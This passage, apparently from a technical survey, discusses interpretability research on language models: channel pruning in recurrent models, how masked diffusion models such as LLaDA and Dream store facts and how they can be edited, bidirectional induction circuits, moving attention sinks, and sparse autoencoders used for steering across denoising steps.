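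Menezes and Kyrillidis scored the channels of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by combining their state contents with the readout. Removing the lowest-scoring half raised perplexity from 13.17 to 14.23, while removing a random half raised it to 17.77. Removing the half with the smallest weights raised it to 29.34, so weight size was a worse guide than chance. Some channels with small weights were very active, and others with large weights were nearly idle. Scoring channels by state contents alone was only slightly worse than the combined score when half were removed, with a perplexity of 14.56. When 90% were removed, it gave a perplexity of 2,158, against 25.07 for the combined score.

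Removing channels harms smaller models more. Removing half the channels from a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 raised perplexity by 3.2 points, so results on small models may not carry over to large ones. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, found similar redundancy in recurrent models of up to 7 billion parameters and in a 9-billion-parameter hybrid, where they could often remove half the key channels with a modest rise in perplexity.

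Pruned channels may have contributed to the model's predictions even if perplexity stays low after their removal. Other components may have compensated, as later attention layers do in some hybrids, and perplexity averages over many tokens that can be predicted without distant information.

Retrieval is a harder test, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* to study whole heads in the hybrid Qwen3-Next. They measured each state's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In the Instruct version, removing the high-rank heads, which might seem to store the most, lowered needle retrieval only from 93.8% to 90.6%, while removing low-rank heads lowered it to 46.9%. The contrast was weaker in the Thinking version, where retrieval fell from 90.6% to 62.5% without the high-rank heads and to 43.8% without the low-rank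 ones. All the scores are multiples of 1/32 after rounding, so each test may have had only 32 questions, in which case the drop from 93.8% to 90.6% would be a single answer. Sun and colleagues also report no comparison with removing random heads. Still, the gap between the two groups is large enough to show that heads with higher-rank states aren't necessarily more important.

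## Locating and editing facts in diffusion language models

The editing method ROME can treat the vector at a subject's last token as a stable key to a fact because, in a left-to-right model, that vector doesn't depend on the words that follow. Masked diffusion language models read the whole text at once, so the key can also depend on the words after the subject. Editing methods built for left-to-right models can insert facts into diffusion models, but the edits often fail on reworded questions, reverse questions and answers longer than one token.

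### Training and generation with masks

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA to fill in randomly masked text. For each training text $x$ of $L$ tokens, they draw a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and replace each token with a mask, $M$, with probability $t$. The model receives the masked text $x_t$ and predicts all the missing tokens at once. The loss is

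$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = M]\,\log p(x^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Only masked positions count toward the training loss. Dividing by the masking rate $t$ gives light and heavy masking equal weight overall. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 leaves about 10 predictions with a weight of 10 each, and a rate of 0.9 leaves about 90 with a weight of 1.1 each. The network is an ordinary transformer without the causal mask, so every position can attend to every other.

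To generate text, the model starts from a fully masked response. At each step the masking rate falls from $t$ to a lower rate $s$. The model predicts every masked token, then the sampler remasks a fraction $s/t$ of these predictions and keeps the rest, usually those with the highest probability.

Suppose the prompt is "Where is the Louvre?" and the response has six tokens and three steps. The rate falls from 1 to 2/3, then to 1/3 and then to 0, so the procedure keeps two tokens each time. With □ for a mask, a run might look like this:

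| Step | Input | Predictions for the masks | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | It / is / in / Paris / Paris / . | "It" and the full stop |
| 2 | It □ □ □ □ . | is / in / the / Paris | "is" and "in" |
| 3 | It is in □ □ . | central / Paris | "central" and "Paris" |

In step 1 the model predicts "Paris" twice because it predicts each position separately. Its prediction for the fourth token changes from "Paris" to "the" to "central", which the procedure keeps. The token can't change after that, because unmasked tokens stay fixed until the end in LLaDA's scheme, as *MDPO* (2025) describes. The model can in principle unmask tokens in any order, but *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) found that LLaDA mostly works from left to right, while Dream's order is more flexible.

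### Tracing a fact by masking its subject

Meng and colleagues used random noise to hide the subject from the model, but the choice of corruption can change the results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping in another subject in GPT-2 XL and found that noise made the MLP peak two to five times as high as swapping did. The amount of noise also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that a model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

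Guo and colleagues masked the subject instead, because masked words appear throughout a diffusion model's training. For "The Louvre is in Paris", the clean input is "The Louvre is in □" and the corrupted input is "The □ is in □". They then restored clean activations at the subject's position and computed the indirect effect on the answer in a single pass. Masking the subject also raises the share of masked tokens in the input. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna (2026) found causal evidence that diffusion models compute this share and use it to track how far generation has progressed. Some of the difference between the two runs may therefore be unrelated to the subject.

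In LLaDA, nearly the whole effect came from the first nine layers:

| Restored at the subject's tokens | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Layer-0 attention | 0.238 |
| Layer-0 MLP | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Layer-0 attention and MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0–8 | 0.936 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that layer-0 attention and the MLPs are sufficient only in combination. Restoring the MLP outputs alone recovers 78% of the lost probability, but those outputs come from the clean run and already reflect the attention layer's contribution, so the figure doesn't show that the MLPs can work without that layer.

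To find out what layer-0 attention supplies, the team let the subject's tokens attend to only one kind of token at a time. When they could attend only to the relation's words ("is in"), the effect was 0.199, 84% of the full 0.238. The share was 21% when they could attend only to one another, 3% when each could attend only to itself, and zero when they could attend only to the masked answer. The measurements are noisy (the standard error on the 84% is about 18 percentage points), but the relation's words clearly matter most. Layer 0 apparently mixes the relation's wording into the subject's vector, and the next eight MLPs use the result to look up the fact.

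Dream showed a similar pattern, with a large attention effect at the subject in its first six layers. Park and Jo also found an early attention effect in Qwen2.5. Dream may have inherited part of the pattern from that model, so its result is weaker support than an independent one would be.

### A second peak created by the window

Guo and colleagues first traced facts by restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, as earlier studies of GPT and Mamba had done. The effect peaked at layers 0–8 and again at layers 18–25 at the subject's tokens, as if the model retrieved the fact twice. When they tested one layer at a time, only layer-0 attention had a large effect. No single MLP in either peak had an effect above about 0.03.

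The single-layer test can't distinguish the two peaks because it makes the early MLPs look unimportant too, but restoring each group of MLPs together can. If each MLP has an effect of at most 0.03, eight acting separately should contribute no more than 0.24. Restoring MLPs 1–8 together gave 0.781, more than three times that limit, so the early MLPs must depend on one another. Restoring all the MLPs in the late peak gave 0.207, which small separate contributions can explain. The late peak appears because a ten-layer window adds up many of these small effects.

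The later layers still carry the fact. When the team restored the subject's vectors in layers 0–8 but held them at their corrupted values in layers 18–25, the effect fell from 0.946 to 0.019. The information must therefore stay at the subject's position until at least layer 18. It moves to the masked answer at around layers 25 to 28 of 32. When the team instead restored the late layers and blocked the early ones, the effect stayed at 1.012, but this was inevitable because restoring a full vector overwrites whatever came from the layers below.

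A peak in a window-based trace shows only that the restored layers are sufficient as a group, not that any one of them stores the fact or that two peaks mark separate storage sites. Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 XL that restoring windows also gives more pronounced peaks than summing single-layer effects. Testing single layers, however, misses components that work only as a group. Running both tests, and then blocking one site while restoring another, is much more informative than either test alone.

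### The factual access state

Guo and colleagues call the vector that the early MLPs read the factual access state. It is the residual stream at the position of a visible entity, after layer 0 has added the relation:

$$a = f(\text{entity},\ \text{wording of the relation},\ \text{direction})$$

The direction encodes whether the entity is the subject or the object of the fact. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "Louvre" is the same whether the next words are "is in" or "opened in", but in LLaDA it differs. It can also differ between "is in" and "is located in", although both phrases express the same relation.

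A search experiment gives more direct evidence that this vector contains the relation. It compared Dream's vector for a film after the first layer with vectors for thousands of cards, each stating one fact about a film. Among the four cards about the right film, the vector matched the requested relation 54% of the time. Removing the message that layer-0 attention had copied from the relation's words lowered this to 27%, close to chance, while removing random messages of the same size made no difference. Replacing the message with one for another relation raised the share of matches to that other relation from 15% to 56%. The film was always identifiable from the vector. These results measure only similarity between vectors, not the answers Dream gives.

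Using a separate vector for each entity also helped with questions about two entities. On a larger set of cards, searching with vectors from a late layer of LLaDA retrieved both relevant cards for up to 42% of these questions, compared with at most about 3% for standard search methods that rank cards for the whole question.

Because the access state can form at either entity, diffusion models can look up a fact in reverse. Left-to-right models that learn "A is B" often can't produce A when given B, a failure known as the reversal curse. When Guo and colleagues masked the subject and left the object visible, the object's position took over the subject's role in LLaDA. At that position, the early layers had an effect above 0.9 and layer-0 attention had an effect of about 0.45. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that LLaDA outperformed GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse.

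The same flexibility makes edits fragile, because an edit made with one sentence stores the new answer under one key, and a reworded or reversed question may produce a different key.

### Editors carried over from left-to-right models

Park and Jo adapted MEMIT, an extension of ROME that inserts many facts at once and spreads each edit over several layers. They kept the algorithm but put one mask in the prompt for each token of the new answer. For example, to change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", the editor optimizes the predictions for "Inter" and "Miami" together, with both still masked. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were the best ones to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, so tracing is no more reliable for choosing which layers to edit in diffusion models than in left-to-right ones.

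Edits with one-token answers worked well, but longer answers often failed. The table shows how often the edited models generated the full new answer, over 200 facts for each length:

| Tokens in the answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | – | 100% | 97% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
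| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

The generation loop causes much of this failure. After the first step, one answer token is visible, and the edit did not account for that input. Park and Jo tested edited LLaDA models that correctly predicted every answer token when the whole answer was masked. When they revealed one correct token, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% to 53% of cases. One edit meant to produce "trance" produced "dance", with the second token right and the first wrong.

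Their correction reveals a random subset of the answer's tokens at each optimization step. It also uses more steps (four times as many for LLaDA), but these explain only a small part of the gain. On four-token answers, adding the extra steps while keeping the answer fully masked raised success from 27% to 39%, whereas the full correction raised it to 73%. Revealing tokens at random worked better than revealing them left to right (76% against 59% on three-token answers), even though LLaDA tends to generate in that order. The edit evidently benefits from a variety of partly filled answers.

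In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) traced facts across denoising steps as well as layers. They restored the subject's activations at one layer and step, let generation continue, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer at later steps. In LLaDA, the effect was strongest in the residual stream at layers 8–19, during the second and third of eight steps. Attention and MLP outputs had much smaller effects, and they concluded that the early MLP site found in left-to-right models is absent.

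This seems to contradict Park and Jo, but the two methods differ. Yao and colleagues restored one layer at a time, and Guo and colleagues also found almost no effect for any single MLP. The subject's residual stream would still have a strong effect in the middle layers, because by then it carries the fact the early MLPs retrieved. The timing is less certain, since the map averages only eight facts.

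Their editor leaves the model's weights alone and changes the residual stream at layer 19 during every denoising step:

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,D^\top (UU^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} U h$$

Each row of $U$ is the vector for one subject, and the matching row of $D$ points from the old answer's vector to the new one's. $Uh$ measures how closely the current vector $h$ matches each stored subject, and $s$ sets the strength of the edit. The $\lambda$ term keeps the solution stable, and a further step keeps only the strongest contributions.

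The team used this method to make LLaDA forget facts about fictional authors, by steering its answers toward "I don't know." At the strongest setting, the log-probability of the facts to be forgotten fell by 83 nats. But the edit also damaged facts that the model was supposed to keep:

| Strength $s$ | Fall for facts to forget | Fall for facts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 nats | 1.6 nats |
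| 1 | 6.3 nats | 5.5 nats |
| 2 | 83.2 nats | 54.3 nats |

The settings that preserve other knowledge therefore barely remove the target facts. The same edit, built from 40 facts about fictional authors, also lowered the log-probability of passages from unrelated books and news articles by more than 120 nats. This looks more like general damage than the successful transfer Yao and colleagues describe.

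### Multi-View Edit

ROME's update formula shows why an edit can miss a question. For a new key $k$, the edited matrix gives

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

so $\alpha(k)$ is the share of the edit that the question activates. It equals 1 for the key used in the edit. In LLaDA, Guo and colleagues measured an average of 0.61 for paraphrases, 0.08 for reverse questions and 0.03 for questions about other subjects.

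Their method, Multi-View Edit, prepares one edit for many possible questions:

1. Mark the subject, relation and object in a sentence that states the new fact.
2. Create forward versions of the sentence with the object masked. Some also mask 40% or 70% of the relation's words, and others add a phrase before or after the sentence.
3. Search for a single value that makes the model predict the new object in every version, and average the subject's key over the same versions.
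4. Repeat the process in reverse, with the new object visible and the subject masked, so that the key comes from the object's position.
5. Write both key–value pairs into an early MLP with ROME's update, using a $C$ estimated from randomly masked text.

The main experiments edited layer 7 and tested the results on BAKE, a benchmark with reverse questions. An edit counts as successful if the model prefers the desired answer to the competing one:

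| Edit | LLaDA, paraphrases | LLaDA, reverse | Dream, paraphrases | Dream, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4% | – | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 73.0% | 22.5% | 88.4% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, relation always visible | 65.5% | 42.0% | 87.5% | 73.0% |
| Multi-View Edit | 84.6% | 63.2% | 96.3% | 83.6% |

Published editors for left-to-right models gained less than three points on reverse questions, but those results come from other models and other sets of facts, so the forward-only row is a better comparison. It shows that bidirectional attention doesn't carry an edit over to the reverse question, and that the editor has to insert the reverse association separately. Masking the relation's words adds another 21 points in LLaDA. This gain persisted when the team gave both methods 14 versions of the sentence per direction, so it doesn't come from using more versions.

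The key explains the gains on reverse questions better than those on paraphrases. Adding a reverse key raised the activated share on reverse questions from 0.08 to 0.56, and the full method raised it to 0.61. On paraphrases the share barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.62, but the edit's effect on the logits more than doubled, so the improvement there must come mainly from a value that works in more contexts. Rewording changes the key, but this seems to be only part of the reason single-sentence edits fail on paraphrases.

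Free-form answers are a harder test. On 2,272 questions that each model had answered wrongly before editing, Multi-View Edit made 32.5% of LLaDA's answers and 44.6% of Dream's at least partly right. For paraphrased questions, the figures were 25.5% and 39.3%. Adding Park and Jo's partly revealed answers to the method raised LLaDA's results to 51.1% on the original questions and 43.7% on paraphrases. Multi-View Edit appears to correct how the model gets from the question to the fact, while the partly revealed answers correct how it writes out the answer.

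Repeated edits also cause side effects. After 100 edits, about 99% of the edits still worked, but the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged had fallen from 100% to 73%. Most of that drop occurred in the first ten edits. The method also requires someone to mark the subject, relation and object in each sentence, which is easy on benchmarks but harder for sentences with qualifications or several claims.

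## Circuits in diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models perform induction, as left-to-right transformers do, but they need a different query to search the context. A left-to-right model searches with the current token, whereas a diffusion model predicts at a mask, and every mask has the same embedding. Catruna found that small diffusion models search with the neighbouring tokens on both sides of the mask instead.

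### Induction from both sides

Catruna trained matched pairs of attention-only transformers with one, two or three layers. Each pair consisted of a diffusion model and a left-to-right model with the same design, data and training schedule. They differed only in their objective and in which positions they could attend to. In the test, a sequence of 256 random tokens appears twice. Some tokens in one copy are masked, and the diffusion model must recover them from the other copy. The left-to-right model reads the same sequence unmasked and predicts each next token.

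The induction score is the rise in the correct token's log-probability, in nats, compared with a sequence that doesn't repeat. One-layer models of both kinds scored near zero. In deeper models, induction appeared abruptly after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps, and it appeared earlier in the diffusion models. Two-layer diffusion models ended with a score of 4.13 when the intact copy came first, which makes the correct token about 60 times as likely. They scored 4.07 when the intact copy came second, a case that a left-to-right model can't handle.

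When only the neighbours to the left of the mask were visible, the diffusion models scored 2.23 and the left-to-right models scored 3.46, so the diffusion models were not better at using the same information. With both sides visible, the diffusion models scored 4.39, close to the sum of their scores for each side alone.

Suppose the sequence "W X A Y R" appears again as "W X □ Y R". In the first layer, a previous-token head records each position's left neighbour and a next-token head records its right neighbour. Both A and the mask then carry the information "X on the left, Y on the right". Induction heads in the second layer match the two records, attend from the mask to A and raise A's logit. The steps compare with the standard circuit as follows:

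| Step | Left-to-right model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Position that makes the prediction | The second X | The mask |
| What the first layer records at A | X came before | X is on the left, Y is on the right |
| Source of the query | The embedding of X | The neighbours recorded at the mask |
| Where A can be | Earlier in the text | Earlier or later |
| Final step | Raise the logit of A | Raise the logit of A |

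In the standard circuit, an earlier head only has to supply the key, an arrangement that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls K-composition. First-layer heads in the diffusion model supply the query as well as the key.

Catruna tested this in six models with two or three layers, after removing their normalization layers so that each attention score splits exactly into contributions from earlier components. The models' full induction scores were 3.5 to 4.9 nats. Replacing the previous-token head's output with its average on non-repeating text lowered the score by 2.1 to 3.3 nats, and doing the same to the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3 nats. In some models the two drops add up to more than the full score, because both replacements disrupt the same copying step. Each model had four or five induction heads, which put 25% to 70% of their attention on the right source token.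 The next-highest head put about 3% there.

To separate the two pathways, Catruna gave the models conflicting evidence. For the query "X □ Y", one earlier passage, "X A Q", matched only on the left, and another, "J B Y", matched only on the right. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction toward B, and removing the next-token head shifted it toward A, so either pathway can influence the prediction on its own.

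The weights also fit this account. The match between neighbour records added 2.7 to 8.3 to an induction head's attention score, while no other term reached 2.4. One representative head made the token it attended to the top prediction for only about a fifth of the vocabulary, so the circuit probably needs several heads to copy reliably. The circuit also uses slightly more context than the two adjacent tokens. The score was 2.28 when one token on each side matched and 4.29 when two on each side matched, and further matches added almost nothing.

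These models are small, have no MLPs, and were tested on random tokens. The circuit may also differ in models such as DiffusionGemma, which start from random tokens instead of masks, because each noisy position then contains a misleading token.

### Retraining a left-to-right model

Dream is a retrained Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA is a retrained LLaMA-2-7B. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the important connections before and after this retraining on four tasks:

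- **Indirect object identification:** complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to".
- **Greater-than:** give a year later than the one in the prompt.
- **Countdown:** combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) = 24.
- **Semantic infilling:** supply a missing phrase that fits the text on both sides.

The first two tasks can be solved from the text before the answer alone, while the last two depend on the whole sequence. To check this grouping, the team measured whether Dream's prediction of a token became more certain when the input also included the text after it.

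They scored connections with the form of edge attribution patching that averages gradients between corrupted and clean inputs. They corrupted inputs by changing only visible words or numbers, such as a name, and left the masks in place. For each pair, they used 500 examples that both models had answered correctly and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring connections in each model. The table converts their overlap measure into the approximate number of connections the two models share. The average layer is weighted by attribution score.

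| Task | Models | Shared connections | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen, Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen, Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
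| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining mostly preserves circuits for tasks that depend on earlier text, and rebuilds them in earlier layers for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. The Countdown results clearly support this. The rebuilt computation also came with better performance, as Dream solved 47.7% of all Countdown problems and Qwen solved 23.6%.

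The other tasks fit less well. Dream shares more connections with Qwen on infilling than on indirect objects, the opposite of what the conclusion predicts. The large shift in depth on infilling is also uncertain. Dream's average layer was 3.8 in the main analysis, which used three denoising steps, but about 10.6 when the team repeated the analysis with two steps and with four. At 10.6, the shift would be about three layers, smaller than the shift on the greater-than task.

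The overlap also depends on the corruption used. When the team swapped the names in a different way, the number of shared connections on the indirect-object task rose from 324 to about 561. The comparison is further complicated because retraining changed both the data and the objective, as the team acknowledges. Training Qwen further on the same data with its original left-to-right objective would show how much of the circuit changes without diffusion.

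Ablations show that the connections matter. Removing the ones both models share lowered indirect-object accuracy to 28.1%, while removing equally many unshared ones left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, zeroing selected components in layers 2–8 of the diffusion model lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while zeroing random or later components left it at 89.4%. This confirms that the early components are necessary, but not that retraining made them necessary. Zeroing the matching components in the original model would test whether it did.

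The team also reports that individual components are less specialized after retraining. They read each important component's output with the logit lens and measured the gap between its two highest-scoring tokens. On the greater-than task, the gap averaged 3.11 in Qwen and 0.09 in Dream, but only 0.11 in LLaMA and 0.04 in DiffuLLaMA, so most of the contrast comes from Qwen.

### Which denoising step a circuit describes

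A circuit can change between denoising steps as the model fills in masked tokens. Kong and colleagues scored the connections at each step and averaged the scores, using one step for the indirect-object task and as many as 13 for Countdown. More than 70% of the selected components were the same from step to step, but the connections between them varied more. An averaged circuit may therefore not match what the model does at any one step. For example, over 12 steps, a connection that scores 12 once and 0 otherwise has the same average as one that scores 1 every time.

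Researchers also have to decide what to measure when a step predicts many tokens at once. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, add up the log-probabilities of the target tokens:

$$F_t = \sum_i m_i \log p_t(y_i)$$

Here $p_t(y_i)$ is the probability of target token $y_i$ at step $t$, and $m_i$ is 1 for positions included in the sum and 0 for the rest. The targets can be the tokens the model has already chosen or a fixed answer. If they are the model's own tokens, the sum gains terms as generation proceeds, so scores from different steps are comparable only after adjusting for length.

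Aswal and Hudelot then use gradients to divide the score among the prompt's tokens, separately for each layer and step. They tested this on DiffuGPT, a diffusion model made from GPT-2, with questions that require a chain of facts. When the model answered correctly, the facts on the right chain received more of the score than expected by chance. This concentration grew toward the later layers and weakened over the denoising steps, so tracing only the last step would have understated it. They present the method as a first check that takes little compute, to be run before causal experiments.

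Tracing one step also answers only one of several questions. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, distinguishes between explaining an intermediate prediction, finding the step that fixed "Paris" as the answer, and finding the prompt words that led to it. To find the decisive step, a researcher has to change one step and then run generation to the end.

Catruna's experiments give the best evidence on whether a circuit found at one masking level works at another. With two visible neighbours on each side of the mask, the induction score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as the share of masked tokens increased to 90%. When the nearby tokens were masked, the score fell to about 0.5. The circuit therefore works at every masking level, but the nearby tokens it needs are often masked. If masks fall at random, both immediate neighbours are visible 81% of the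 time at 10% masking, but only 1% of the time at 90%.

The masking level also affects how certain the model is of its predictions. After the first attention layer, a linear probe at a single position could estimate the share of masked tokens in the whole text, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 to 0.91. Adding distant masks made the model less certain of its prediction even when the nearby tokens stayed the same. Catruna copied the direction that encodes the masking level from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one, which reproduced about 40% of this effect on average. A patch between two denoising steps can therefore change the answer just by changing the model's estimate of how much is masked. Keeping the masks identical in both runs, as Kong and colleagues did, avoids this.

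Some diffusion models generate blocks of text from left to right but fill in the tokens within each block in parallel, as *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes. LLaDA can also generate in blocks, but its attention still covers the whole sequence. In a block-causal model such as Steerling, introduced in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a mask token can't attend to later blocks. Catruna's circuit would then have no right neighbour to use at the end of a block, and could copy from later text only within the block.

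### Attention sinks that move

Attention sinks in left-to-right transformers usually stay at the first token, but in diffusion models they can form anywhere. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) found that these sinks often move between denoising steps. In LLaDA the largest sink tends to move right as the model completes successive blocks. In Dream it often starts at the rightmost mask and moves left. MMaDA, a multimodal model built from LLaDA, has fewer sinks, and they mostly stay in place.

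These sinks seem to absorb spare attention, as they do in other transformers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that sink tokens in LLaDA have value vectors with an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens, so attending to them adds little to the residual stream. The team suggests that sinks move because the model uses masks to absorb spare attention, and the set of masks keeps changing.

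Studies disagree, however, on what share of sinks are masks. Rulli and colleagues counted masks as 37% of LLaDA's sinks and 32% of Dream's. In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported that masks made up about 2% of sinks and line breaks 61%. They averaged attention over heads before looking for sinks, whereas Rulli and colleagues examined each head separately, which may explain part of the difference.

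Zhang and colleagues also trained models with an extra token that every position can attend to but that attends only to itself. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, from 35.2% to 48.9%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gain was much smaller, from 59.5% to 61.3%. The token worked about equally well at the start or the end of the text, as expected if it only absorbs attention.

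Diffusion models depend much less on any particular sink. Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to the strongest sinks while the models solved grade-school maths problems:

| Sinks blocked | Llama 3.1 | LLaDA | Dream | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 76% | 82% | 54% |
| 1 | 2% | 75% | 79% | 53% |
| 5 | 2% | 73% | 78% | 54% |
| 10 | 1% | 55% | 75% | 37% |

The comparison may exaggerate the difference because the team found the sinks at one step and blocked them at the next. A moving sink could be elsewhere by then, whereas Llama's stays in place. MMaDA's sinks also mostly stay in place, and blocking one or five of them did little harm, but most of its layers have no clear sink to block.

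Rulli and colleagues suggest that diffusion models recover from a missing attention sink because they unmask their most confident predictions first and can fill in the disrupted positions at a later step. Making the models unmask tokens in a fixed order would test this.

Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, tried to use the instability to compress models by reducing the influence of sink tokens when deciding which weights to remove. With half of LLaDA's weights removed, the average benchmark score was 53.2, against 52.7 for the standard version of the same pruning method. With a second pruning method, the sink-aware and standard versions scored nearly the same, so the practical benefit is small.

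Dai and colleagues argue that mobile sinks help diffusion models use information in a prompt. Adding retrieved documents raised average scores on question answering and similar tasks by 25.7 points for LLaDA and 13.2 for Dream, compared with 7.4 and 9.6 for the left-to-right models Llama and Qwen. When the team moved the relevant document, attention in the diffusion models followed it, while attention in the left-to-right models stayed on the first token. But the team didn't intervene on the sinks to test whether they cause the gains, and LLaDA had the lowest score without documents, which left it the most room to improve.

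## Features across denoising steps in diffusion language models

In a masked diffusion model, the activation at a position depends on which other tokens are masked, and it changes as the model fills them in. A researcher training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these activations therefore has to choose how much of the text to mask and which positions to sample.

### Training on partly masked text

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) masked each training text at a random rate between 0 and 1 and ran Dream-7B or LLaDA-8B once on the masked text. They trained one SAE on the activations at masked positions and another on those at visible positions. A visible position starts with the embedding of a known token, whereas all the content at a masked position comes from context.

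Each SAE has about 16,000 features and uses the Top-K rule, which keeps the K most active features at each position and sets the rest to zero. The team trained SAEs at six layers of each diffusion model, and trained matching SAEs on two left-to-right models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Qwen is the closer comparison for Dream because it is Dream's parent model.

LLaDA and Dream receive only the partly masked text, not the step number (*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). An SAE trained on all masking rates can therefore cover a whole generation run. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah trained such SAEs on Dream, LLaDA and two 124-million-parameter diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD, in *Steering Without Breaking* (2026). Feature activity varied by less than 15% across masking rates, which suggests that one SAE per model is enough.

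### Why an SAE can lower the loss

Wang and colleagues checked how faithful their SAEs were by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring the change in the model's loss on masked tokens. This replacement usually raises the loss in a left-to-right model, but SAEs with few active features lowered it in the early layers of Dream and LLaDA.

The team counts this improvement in the SAEs' favour, but a perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged. In LLaDA, the change in loss generally shrank toward zero as the team allowed more active features, so the improvement must come from what the sparse reconstruction omits. The team didn't test why omitting it helps.

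The SAE might pull activations toward what is typical of its training text, much as light fine-tuning would, but the Qwen and LLaMA SAEs were trained on the same text and showed little or no such effect. The reconstruction might instead make an overconfident model less confident, which lowers the loss whenever the model would have been confidently wrong. This explanation is less likely for LLaDA. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) found that, on text with 40% of its tokens masked, the average gap between LLaDA's confidence and its accuracy was only 3.4 percentage points at the first denoising step.

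An explanation more specific to diffusion is that early activations carry incidental details of the current masking pattern, which the SAE drops. Keeping only the leading principal components of the activations would also drop small details. If this lowered the loss as much as the SAE does, the improvement would not depend on the SAE's features.

### Steering at every step

Wang and colleagues steered both kinds of model by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream, using the same range of strengths $\alpha$. The diffusion models wrote 30 tokens over 30 denoising steps and were steered at each step. Wang and colleagues steered all positions in Dream, but only those still masked in LLaDA. They scored the results as $S = C + 0.3P$, where $C$ is the gain in how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept and $P$ is the relative fall in perplexity, which is negative when the text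 becomes less fluent. For example, a concept gain of 0.22 with a 37% rise in perplexity scores $0.22 - 0.11 = 0.11$.

The table gives each score, with the concept gain in brackets:

| Layer | Qwen | Dream, masked-position SAE | Dream, visible-position SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 (0.16) | 0.11 (0.14) | 0.10 (0.13) |
| 5 | 0.08 (0.18) | 0.11 (0.13) | 0.12 (0.17) |
| 10 | 0.08 (0.18) | 0.13 (0.17) | 0.10 (0.19) |
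| 14 | 0.14 (0.22) | 0.11 (0.22) | 0.01 (0.20) |
| 23 | 0.15 (0.28) | 0.24 (0.35) | 0.16 (0.26) |
| 27 | −0.02 (0.03) | 0.29 (0.29) | 0.38 (0.33) |

Qwen has the best score at layer 14. Dream scores higher at layers 1, 5 and 10, but mainly because its text stays more fluent; Qwen's concept gains at those layers are about as large or larger. Steering changes Dream's text clearly more than Qwen's only at layers 23 and 27. An injection at layer 27, the last layer, mostly raises the probability of particular words. Dream fills in its most confident predictions first, so those words may enter the text early and influence all later predictions.

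At layer 1, LLaDA scored 0.13 and LLaMA scored −2.29. LLaMA's score implies that its perplexity rose almost ninefold, so the injection was probably too strong for that layer. At layer 26, LLaDA's better SAE scored 0.20 and LLaMA's SAE scored 0.04. But at layer 6, LLaMA's concept gain was larger: 0.18, compared with 0.16 and 0.11 for LLaDA's two SAEs.

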